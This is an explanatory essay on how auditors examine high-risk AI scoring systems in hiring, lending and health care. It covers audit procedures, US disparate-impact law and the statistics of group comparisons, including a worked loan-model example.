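# Auditing High-Risk AI Systems in Health, Finance and Employment

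## What is an audit of a high-risk AI system?

In an audit of an AI system, an auditor examines the system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Audits matter most for systems that help to make decisions about people. For example, a retailer that receives several hundred applications for a handful of posts might use software to score each CV, and a recruiter then opens only those above a cut-off. A bank might use a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, and a loan officer then refuses everyone above a set level. A hospital might rank its patients by predicted need and offer the top few per cent a nurse who coordinates their care.

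High-risk AI systems in health, finance and employment work in much the same way. Developers fit a model to data about past cases, such as earlier hires, old loans or patient records. The model then produces a score for each new person. Somebody chooses a threshold that turns the score into an outcome, and a recruiter, loan officer or nurse acts on it, with more or less freedom to disagree. Problems can arise at any of these steps. The data may reflect past prejudice, or the score may predict something other than what its users think it does. If a bank lowers the highest predicted chance of default it will accept from 6% to 4%, it will refuse more people even though the model hasn't changed. A busy recruiter may follow the score without questioning it.

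Such a system usually involves two organisations, a provider that builds or sells it and a deployer that uses it on people. If the retailer bought its software, the vendor holds the model and the training data, while the retailer holds the applicants' records and may set the cut-off. An auditor may need evidence from both. The split also makes it less clear who is responsible when the system fails. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) point out in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that firms which build other companies' models into their products may have to answer for failures in technology they hardly control.

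In ordinary terms, an AI system is high-risk when a wrong or unfair decision can seriously damage someone's health, safety, livelihood or rights. The risk depends more on how the software is used than on the software itself. A program that sorts text can do much more harm when screening job applications than when filtering spam. In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, acknowledged that it is difficult to designate systems as high-risk without considering a particular use, but still recommended compulsory audits for those that regulators do designate. The European Union's AI Act also classifies systems largely by use, and its high-risk classes include recruitment tools and medical devices (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025).

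### The four parts of an audit

An audit needs an object, criteria, evidence, and a conclusion that someone relies on. This scheme comes from accountancy. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists the elements of any assurance engagement (a check on behalf of people who cannot do it themselves) as a three-party relationship, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. The three parties are the practitioner, the party responsible for the subject matter, and the intended users of the report. ICAEW's *The five elements* requires at least one user other than the responsible party, though that user may belong to the same organisation, as when a board wants a check on its managers.

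For the retailer, the object of the audit might be the CV-scoring model and its cut-off. One criterion might be that women's pass rate is at least a stated fraction of men's. The evidence would be a year of scores and the sex of each applicant, and the conclusion would go to the board, a regulator or the public.

What an audit can establish depends heavily on its criteria. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who write from the audit firm BABL AI, want criteria that an auditor can observe or verify and that permit an unambiguous opinion on each. "The system is fair" does not meet that standard. A narrow criterion meets it easily but leaves everything outside it unexamined. For example, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) recount in *Outsider Oversight* that the facial-recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across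 demographic groups under a civil-liberties organisation's test method while facing legal actions over how it had obtained its images of faces.

An auditor can gather evidence by testing the system directly or by checking tests that the operator has already run. Lam and colleagues prefer checking the operator's tests, though they accept that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. One of their reasons is that auditors who run the tests themselves may be less able to judge those tests impartially.

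Others use the word "audit" more loosely. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, found that people apply it to anything from repeated queries of a search engine to a study of a company's quality management. Outsiders can hardly verify a company's statement that its system has passed an audit if they cannot tell what kind of examination the company means.

### Checks that resemble audits

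A benchmark evaluation runs a model on a fixed set of tasks and reports a score. It need not concern any particular operator or population, and nobody has to decide whether the score is good enough. An auditor may use a benchmark as evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the criterion covers. Davis and colleagues note that aviation auditors must be independent, follow a traceable procedure under a standard, and test at the level of the requirement, so a claim about the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. By that rule, a model's accuracy on old medical records is weak evidence that a hospital's nurses are reaching the right patients.

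An impact assessment is more open-ended than an audit. An organisation considers whom a system might affect and how, then lists the risks in order of priority. Raji and colleagues observe that impact assessments are often written by much the same staff who would carry out an internal audit. Lam and colleagues distinguish the two by their results, since an effective external audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail.

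In certification, a certifying body relies on an audit to attest that what was audited meets a standard. The 2025 international standard ISO/IEC 42006 specifies who may audit and certify an organisation's AI management system, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). A certificate for an AI management system covers how a company runs its AI work, so a company that holds one can still deploy a biased model.

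Conformity assessment is the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. The provider sometimes does it alone and sometimes with an outside body. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) counts it as a type of audit but contrasts its purpose with that of researchers and civil-society groups, who look for harm whether or not a rule forbids it.

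Writers also disagree about the word "assurance". In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reserve "audit" for checks on outcomes, mostly after launch, and use "assurance" for a continuing examination that also covers the development process. They acknowledge that other writers call both audits.

### Who audits, and what they examine

The operator's own staff carry out an internal audit. In a commissioned audit, the operator hires another party to do it. An external auditor, such as a regulator, journalist or academic, works without being hired by the operator.

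Standards bodies and researchers often speak of first-, second- and third-party audits, but they define these terms differently. In ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a second-party audit is typically a customer's audit of its supplier, which would include a bank's audit of the vendor of its credit model. Hartmann and colleagues use the term for an audit by a consultancy that the developer pays. For Raji and colleagues, a third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the audit, and investigations by journalists and academics, though valuable, do not conventionally count as audits. The phrase "third-party audit" in a company's brochure therefore means little unless the reader knows who chose and paid the auditor.

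More independent auditors tend to have less access to the system. According to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), external auditors can often see only a model's outputs, whereas internal auditors can examine the training data and intermediate models that companies protect as trade secrets. But an internal auditor's employer can hide the findings. The paper cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

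Audits also differ in what they examine. A governance audit covers the organisation, including who approved the model, what tests it had to pass and who handles complaints. A model audit covers the software and its outputs. An audit of effects in use follows what happens to people once someone has received the model's score. Mökander draws a broader distinction between process-oriented and technology-oriented audits, and argues that auditors should combine them.

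The writer Cathy O'Neil describes a woman with a competitive CV who could not get a job because a data-gathering program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode and added an alleged criminal offence to her file. Recruiters' vetting software used that file, so testing the software on clean data would not have revealed the error.

Most attention still goes to the model. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Rismani and co-workers in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI concerned the model and only 3% concerned the full system. Their own search, which ran to late 2024, narrowed 4,259 documents on AI auditing to 58 that looked at how a system's parts and surroundings fit together. Twenty of the 58 dealt with health care, seven with hiring and three with finance. Thirty-eight proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one.

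### Unequal treatment and unequal results

Many audits in these sectors look for discrimination, and their criteria draw on discrimination law. The law forbids discrimination based on traits such as race or sex, and a group defined by such a trait is called a protected group. US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, as when an employer rejects a woman because she is a woman. Disparate impact requires no intent, and the law firm Cohen Milstein describes it as a challenge to a practice that is neutral on its face but has an adverse effect.

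The U.S. Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*. The company required a high-school diploma or passing scores on intelligence tests for jobs at a generating plant. Neither requirement was intended to measure whether someone could learn a particular job, according to FindLaw's case summary. The justices read the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as forbidding practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

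Under Title VII, the Act's part on employment, as Congress amended it in 1991, an employer can still defend a practice that produces unequal results by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, in a case against a Pennsylvania transport authority, applied that language to a cutoff score for entry-level jobs, so the choice of threshold can itself be a practice the employer has to defend.

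Disparate impact is usually the more useful idea for scoring software. Even if a developer deletes sex from the data, other entries, such as a gap in employment, may still reveal much of the same information. An auditor therefore compares results across groups, commonly using the impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group), and then tests whether the score predicts what the job or loan requires.

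US federal agencies have been abandoning the disparate impact doctrine. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule ending its use of the doctrine under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the health department has removed it from its Title VI civil-rights regulations. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the federal employment commission's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional. Zheliabovskii (2026) noted in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*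 that the opinion does not change Title VII itself and that private plaintiffs can still sue.

### Where the practice came from

The word "audit" has two histories. Mökander dates modern financial auditing from 1844, when a British statute required company directors to issue audited accounts to investors. Its purpose is largely reassurance. The other kind of audit aims to detect discrimination as it happens. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed tests in which people who differed in race but were otherwise as similar as possible approached the same landlords. Researchers later applied the method to written job applications. In a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), which Mökander describes, fictitious résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names.

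Banks and medical regulators turned to auditing out of a different concern, whether the product works. The US Federal Reserve's supervisory letter SR 11-7 called on banks to evaluate their own models, which Lam and colleagues classify as internal auditing. The US Food and Drug Administration examines medical AI tools before they reach the market, though Raji and colleagues criticize it for largely deferring to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data.

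In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues applied the discrimination test to software. They open with SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system. Employees noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the company arranged the display to favour its own flights. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system for this purpose. In 1984 US regulators required the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria on request.

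Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern software. No programmer writes a line that tells the computer to discriminate by race, and the harm may arise only when a particular algorithm meets particular data. An auditor has to feed in cases and watch what comes out. They set out five designs:

| Design | What the researcher does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm | Companies keep it secret, and the code alone may not reveal its behaviour |
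| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users or collects their records with consent | No random assignment; memories are unreliable |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated automated queries | Terms of service and, in 2014, US computer-crime law |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users | The same legal risk, plus the injection of false data |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits many people as testers | Cost |

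They thought crowdsourcing was the most promising approach. They also noted that the housing tests estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually singles out one company, which is likely to fight back.

Sandvig and colleagues wrote about internet platforms, where anyone can type in a query. A researcher can still send a fictitious CV to an employer, but has no comparable way to submit a fictitious patient to a hospital's model. Asking real users is little help with hospital models either. Sandvig and colleagues ruled out that design for health and financial transactions because of privacy concerns.

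## What steps does an audit follow from scope to report?

The designs that Sandvig and colleagues set out in 2014 help outsiders get data from a system whose owner will not cooperate. An auditor who has the operator's cooperation may instead have hundreds of documents to read, a dozen people to interview and a model to test, and has to decide where to begin and how much evidence is enough for a conclusion. Davis and colleagues found more than 28 distinct approaches to this work among the proposals they reviewed, including protocols, scorecards and plug-ins. The four procedures below each run from scope to report, and they differ most in who decides what is good enough.

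### Auditing a system before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by a group of researchers, most of them at Google, sets out a procedure called SMACTR for a company's own audit team. The name stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, where an "artifact" is a document or other record. The team works through these stages while engineers are still developing the product, so the company can change or abandon it.

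During scoping, the auditors read the product team's requirements document and the company's statement of AI principles. They look at similar systems elsewhere and consider whom this one might harm. They then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. They do little direct work on the system itself at this stage.

During mapping, the auditors find out who built what. They list the people involved, review the design history and interview engineers and managers, partly to learn what the team's official metrics leave out. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and decides which to test first.

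During artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to see which records exist. These may include datasheets, which describe a dataset and how its makers collected it, and model cards, which give a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If a record is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write it.

Most of the testing begins only then. The auditors give the system cases chosen to make it fail, and chart each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. They gather everything into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and condense it into a summary report.

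Two hypothetical clients show how differently an audit can end. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors realise that the booth may not work for autistic people or people whose culture discourages smiling in photographs. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces, ask users for permission and go ahead. The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. That project may stall or end, because a false alarm may break up a family and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead.

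SMACTR has no pass mark, however. For example, it doesn't specify how small a performance gap between groups must be before a model can launch. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* suggests only that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Until a company chooses a threshold, its auditors can rank risks but have no agreed point at which to stop a launch.

### Judging a system against fixed criteria

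Lam and colleagues model their "criterion audit" on financial assurance. An independent auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard, so someone has to set the criteria before the auditor gathers evidence. They show how to write such criteria for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

The law requires little more than a calculation of impact ratios. Lam and colleagues drew up 14 criteria, of which eight cover the calculation, three cover governance and three cover the company's own risk assessment. They added the governance and risk criteria because they think a purely mathematical view of bias misses too much. They also list the evidence that would satisfy each criterion. For example, a company that uses a cut-off score must justify the level it chose, and must disclose every setting that users can change and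 whether it affects who passes. Whoever is accountable for bias must have influence over changes to the product.

The audit then has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents, and the auditor forms a first opinion on each criterion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by reading communication logs or watching the company's staff repeat a calculation, and reaches a final opinion.
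4. The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may see it first, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions.
5. The system receives a certificate recording the outcome.

Even with fixed criteria, much depends on judgement. A hiring tool with an impact ratio below 0.8 does not fail automatically. The company has to justify the disadvantage, and the auditor decides whether the justification is adequate, so two auditors could look at the same ratio and disagree.

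The meaning of a pass may also be unclear. Financial auditors choose among four types of opinion with settled definitions, including a disclaimer, in which the auditor explains why they are giving no opinion. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent.

### Company records and effects on people

In *capAI* (2022), Floridi, Holweg and colleagues designed a procedure for companies preparing for the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that few other studies have paid much attention to how the individual procedures work.

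The main document in *capAI* is an internal review protocol with 40 items that follow a system from design through development, evaluation and operation to retirement. Each item names the person who must answer it and often the evidence they should supply. For example, a data scientist documents how the model performed on test data, while the product owner describes how users can complain. One item appears three times, because the model has to reach the company's chosen level of performance in training, in testing and in live use.

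Outsiders see much less. A summary datasheet supplies twelve entries for the EU's public database, such as the provider's name, the system's purpose and the countries where it is on sale, but no test results. An optional external scorecard describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance, preferably with a numerical risk score. Apart from that score, a customer would learn when the company last reviewed the system but not what the review found. The protocol stays confidential, though a company may produce it as evidence in a legal dispute.

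*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) focuses more on what happens once people use a system. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned the checklist and published it in 2024, but the checklist does not necessarily represent the board's official position. Many of its questions refer to articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

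The auditor starts with a model card and a record of which documents exist, and the company has to justify any gaps. The auditor then draws a map that separates the model from the system and the process. At a bank, the model might estimate the chance of default, the system would include the application form and data feeds, and the process would extend to the loan officer's decision and how it is used.

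The auditor then looks for bias at eight points, from when someone records the world as data to when decisions affect it. For instance, the data may already contain historical prejudice, while automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer too readily, appears only when staff use the output. After testing the results for different groups, the auditor can add an adversarial audit, collecting evidence of the system's effects without relying on the company, for example by interviewing users or creating fake profiles. This evidence can also show whether the information the company gave earlier was complete and accurate.

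Galdon Clavell expects auditors to propose repairs and monitor those repairs, which financial auditors do not do. She concedes that an audit of an existing system does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. SMACTR is better placed to raise that question because its auditors start work before launch.

| Procedure | Who sets the criteria? | Can a system fail? | What becomes public? |
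|---|---|---|---|
| SMACTR | The company, from its own principles | The company can abandon it, but there is no pass mark | Nothing by rule; findings go mainly to the company |
| Criterion audit | Whoever turns the law or standard into criteria | Yes, on each criterion and overall | The criteria, the result and the opinion, at least in part |
| capAI | The draft AI Act, with performance levels that the company chooses | Yes, against the company's own levels | The datasheet and, optionally, the scorecard |
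| Galdon Clavell's checklist | Data protection law and the auditor's choice of fairness measures | Yes, but without a numerical pass mark | A public version of the report |

A criterion audit is probably most useful to a regulator or customer, because they can compare the verdict with the criteria. The other three are better suited to finding problems that nobody wrote a criterion for. An organisation can also combine them. Lam and colleagues, for example, expect external auditors to use the records that an internal team has produced with a procedure such as SMACTR.

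### A loan model from start to finish

Suppose a bank has used a vendor's model for a year to decide on personal loans of up to €10,000, and now hires an audit firm to examine it. The firm could combine the four procedures as follows.

| Step | Evidence | Test | A finding that would fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Requirements document; list of products that use the score | Compare intended use with actual use | Staff also use the score to set overdraft limits, a use that nobody has validated |
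| 2. Criteria | Written criteria, with figures, dated before any testing | Ask two auditors whether they would reach the same verdict on the same evidence | "The model is fair", with no measure |
| 3. Map | Interviews; a diagram of the model, the software around it and the staff's decisions | Follow 50 applications from form to decision | An old rule rejects anyone who has moved house in the past six months before the model sees the application, and nobody is responsible for the rule |
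| 4. Documents | Model card, datasheet, version history, vendor contract | Match the documents to the version in use | The documents describe version 3.1, but the bank runs version 3.4 |
| 5. Verification | The bank's test results and the data behind them | Watch an analyst repeat the calculations | The analyst cannot reproduce the results |
| 6. Model test | A year of scores and repayment records | Compare predicted with actual defaults; compare pass rates for men and women; change one entry at a time in sample applications | Far more borrowers default than the model predicted, or women's pass rate is below 0.8 of men's |
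| 7. Effects in use | Final decisions, staff overrides, complaints | Repeat the comparison of men and women on final decisions | Women's approval rate is below 0.8 of men's |
| 8. Report | The auditor's file | Check the overall verdict against each criterion | The report gives a pass although one criterion is unmet |
| 9. Follow-up | A repair plan with names and dates | Repeat steps 6 and 7 after the repair | The bank has changed the system but not tested it again |

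Steps 6 and 7 look similar but can give different results. Suppose 12,000 men and 8,000 women applied. The model passed 7,200 of the men (60%) and 4,080 of the women (51%). The impact ratio is 0.51 divided by 0.60, or 0.85, so the model meets the criterion of 0.8.

Loan officers then reviewed the refusals. They approved 720 of the 4,800 men the model had refused, but only 98 of the 3,920 women. This brought total approvals to 7,920 for men (66%) and 4,178 for women (about 52%), and lowered the ratio to 0.79. The bank fails at step 7, even if every document about the vendor's model is accurate. Retraining the model would be the wrong first fix, because the ratio fell below 0.8 only after the officers' review.

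### Can good records stand in for good results?

Much of the work in these procedures is reading documents, and critics worry that this will replace checking a system's effects. A company could assemble a complete file on a system that harms people. Many answers in the *capAI* protocol are only short descriptions. Lam and colleagues admit that an overly restrictive law could turn their criteria into a box-ticking exercise. Galdon Clavell warns that a model with excellent accuracy in development may still prove harmful when an auditor examines it in use.

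The main argument for reviewing documents is that they contain information that outputs do not. An auditor could not tell from a loan model's approvals alone why the bank chose its cut-off, who agreed to it or which applicants were missing from the training data. Without that information, it is hard to trace a failure to its cause. A system that has not launched also has no effects to observe. Lam and colleagues add that a single organisation may rely on dozens or even hundreds of algorithms, so external auditors can save effort by checking work that an internal team has already done.

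This is a good defence of reading documents before launch, but a weaker one afterwards. It depends on the assumption that a careful process leads to good results, which is plausible but hard to prove. Kim and colleagues base their own procedure on the same assumption and say that testing it rigorously would take long studies across several fields. Once a system is in use, the operator often has the records needed to check its effects directly. The bank in the example already has a year of final decisions, so its auditor has little reason to skip step 7.

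### What happened when people tried them

There is little evidence on how well any of these procedures works. The SMACTR paper illustrates its method with invented clients. Lam and colleagues have used their method in real audits since 2022, but their paper describes the method and its difficulties without reporting what those audits found. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

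SMACTR also depends on engineers who will answer questions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes an attempt to audit the social media platform from outside with only part of its code. The researchers could not speak to engineers or see undisclosed settings. SMACTR's mapping and collection stages would have given them a picture of the system, but they ended up with a list of points they could not investigate further.

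Kim and colleagues came closest to a field trial, using a method that combined ideas from SMACTR and the criterion audit. Their assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to users, then grades the process and the results at each stage of a system's life. The lowest of the four overall grades means the assessor did not get enough access to judge, much like a financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion.

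They tried it on two systems. The first was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. One of the four employees they interviewed attributed the project to the business's eagerness to show it was doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and another employee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. One of its users wanted to know what effect the model had on people further down the line but had no way to find out.

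The trial also showed how quickly evidence disappears. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and staff struggled to recall old decisions. Some people without technical training found the questions hard to follow.

These findings are useful, but they came from interviews. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so the trial provides little evidence on whether their method can be used to judge results. They also did not follow either organisation to see whether it improved.

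Kim and colleagues also asked six specialists in auditing and governance about the procedure. Most thought it was sound, but one, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" agreeing to an outside assessment. Cost was another worry. Kim and colleagues suggest that an organisation with little money should bring in the assessor while it is still deciding whether to build the system. They think this would have made the tagging tool's failure much cheaper.

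## How does an auditor measure differences between groups?

In the loan example, the bank's model passed with an impact ratio of 0.85 and its final decisions failed with 0.79. The two figures are close, and the 0.8 threshold that separates them is a convention. Before relying on either figure, an auditor has to ask whether chance could have produced the gap between groups, and whether approval rates were the right thing to compare.

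### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

In symbols, a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who get the favourable outcome) and its impact ratio are:

$$s_g = \frac{\text{selected in group } g}{\text{applicants in group } g} \qquad r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

If 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men pass a test, the rates are 40% and 60%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.67.

The threshold of 0.8, or four-fifths, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies issued in 1978. According to the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count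 if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual set of candidates.

The agencies meant the rule to guide their own enforcement, as Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. US courts do not treat it as a definition of discrimination either, and can find disparate impact when the ratio is above 0.8 or find none when it is below. Employers still have a strong reason to keep the ratio at 0.8 or higher, because the Guidelines do not require a validation study, which can be expensive, for a procedure without adverse impact.

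The Guidelines may be rescinded. The Justice Department declared them unconstitutional in June 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which described them as "still in effect today". The federal personnel office, OPM, then announced that it was removing them from its own hiring rules, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. The Justice Department objects mainly to the validation requirements and the pressure on employers to make decisions by race. It still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, so even on its view there is a reason to calculate them.

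The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose an insurer approves 98% of men's claims and 90% of women's. The impact ratio is 0.92, but the insurer refuses women's claims five times as often. A group with a selection rate of 80% or more can never fail the four-fifths rule. When most people succeed, an auditor should compare refusals as well.

### Could the gap be chance?

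The usual check is the pooled two-proportion z-test. The auditor first works out the selection rate for both groups together, $\hat{p}$, and then divides the gap between the groups by the typical gap that chance alone would produce if both groups really had that rate:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if $z$ is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when the underlying rates are equal.

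If 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men pass, the combined rate is 0.5, the denominator is about 0.22, and z is about 0.9. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The z-test is only approximate for so few people. Fisher's exact test, which courts also use, is based on the possible arrangements of passes and failures and gives a figure of about 66%. On either test, the ratio of 0.67 is very weak evidence of a real difference between the groups.

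*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found overall selection rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants in one vendor's data. With a hypothetical 10,000 people in each group, the impact ratio is 0.90, well above 0.8, but z is about 8, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

A gap between groups is practically significant if it is large enough to matter, and statistically significant if chance could not easily account for it. An auditor has to assess both. With 100,000 people in each group, the difference between rates of 50.5% and 50.0% is statistically significant at the usual 5% level (z = 2.2), but few people would redesign a hiring process over half a percentage point.

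Bommasani and colleagues count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Requiring both is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but the gap in the bank's model would not count because the ratio is above 0.8, even though z is about 12.6. If women had passed at the same rate as men, another 720 would have passed. An auditor who reports the ratio, z and this shortfall gives the reader much more information than one who reports only whether the gap counts as adverse impact.

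### How many applicants are enough?

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10 of each. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67, but if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have shown adverse impact against men.

Even the larger firm's figures are inconclusive, because their z of 1.6 is below the usual threshold of 1.96. The firm would need about 145 applicants of each sex for the same rates to reach that threshold. An auditor would need nearly 300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. A finding of "no significant difference" from a few dozen applicants is therefore weak evidence that a process is fair.

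Small samples also cause false alarms. Suppose an even-handed process passes half of all applicants. With 10 people in each of two groups, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time. With 100 in each, this still happens roughly one time in nine. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early article in *Management Science*, warned that the rule could lead to large errors, both in finding an impact where there is none and in missing a real one.

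When the numbers are small, the Guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere, to include more people. But if the vendor updated its model in March, a full year of results will come from two different models.

### Why pooling jobs can mislead

Combining applicants from different jobs can hide the differences between groups that the auditor is trying to measure, even though it gives a larger sample.

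| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.4 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

White applicants do badly in job 1 and Black applicants do badly in job 2, with a z of about 4.4 in each, but the pooled result looks perfect because the two differences cancel out. If job 1 is in the warehouse and job 2 is in management, the system is steering people by race, and the pooled ratio doesn't show it.

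Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose 60% of applicants pass for one job and 20% pass for another, with no difference by race in either. If 100 Black and 300 white people apply for the first job, and 300 Black and 100 white people apply for the second, the pooled pass rates are 30% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants. The ratio is 0.6, entirely because Black applicants applied more often for the job that is harder to get. An auditor might still want to know why they did, but changing the scoring model would not help.

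The Guidelines judge the selection process for each job, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors do the same. Statisticians can average the gaps within jobs without mixing the applicants, which fixes the second problem but not the first. Auditors still need to look at each job separately because gaps of 30 points in opposite directions average to zero.

### Many tests and small groups

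If an auditor tests 800 jobs separately and the two groups' underlying rates are equal in every job, about 40 jobs will still show a significant gap at the 5% level by chance.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the jobs an auditor flags. The auditor ranks the tests by p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large by chance), smallest first. With *m* tests and a limit of 5%, the auditor compares the p-value in position *k* with a threshold of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The auditor then flags the last test whose p-value is at or below its threshold, along with every test ranked before it.

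Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, and the correction sets their limits at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The auditor flags the first three jobs, whose p-values are below their limits. Without the correction, the auditor would also flag the fourth, because 0.045 is below 0.05.

Applying the correction can change an audit's main finding. In Bommasani and colleagues' data, it reduced the share of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. They note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much to a regulator, who can investigate a single employer. The correction is most useful for estimating how widespread a problem is, but it is a poor reason to ignore a large gap in a job that somebody has already complained about.

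Auditors should also look at combinations of traits, because a gap may not show up in the totals for sex or race alone. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups apply, and the system passes 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 35 Black women. Women's overall pass rate is 0.86 of men's, and Black applicants' rate is 0.86 of white applicants'. Neither gap is statistically significant. But Black women pass at only 0.58 of the rate for white women or Black men, and that gap is significant (z of about 3.5).

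With 10 people in each group instead of 100, the auditor would again be comparing something like 4 against 6, and could conclude almost nothing. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. A minimum like this prevents extreme ratios, but it also means that audits protect the smallest groups least. Publishing the count and marking the result as inconclusive is better than leaving the group out, because readers may assume that a missing group had no problem. The auditor can then add later applicants until there are enough to test.

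### Errors and calibration

Selection rates show who gets through but not whether the system was right about them. Other measures compare its predictions with what happened. For a loan model that flags applicants as likely to default, they are:

- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of people who would repay whom the model flags.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of people who would default whom the model fails to flag.
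- **Precision:** the share of flagged people who would default.
- **Calibration:** whether a given score means the same chance of default in every group.

A score can be calibrated for two groups and still have different precision in each. Suppose a score of 30% means a 30% chance of default in both groups. If most of the flagged people in one group score just above the cut-off, while many in the other score far above it, precision will be higher in the second group.

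The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the case to show that auditors can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data if nobody has specified the criterion.

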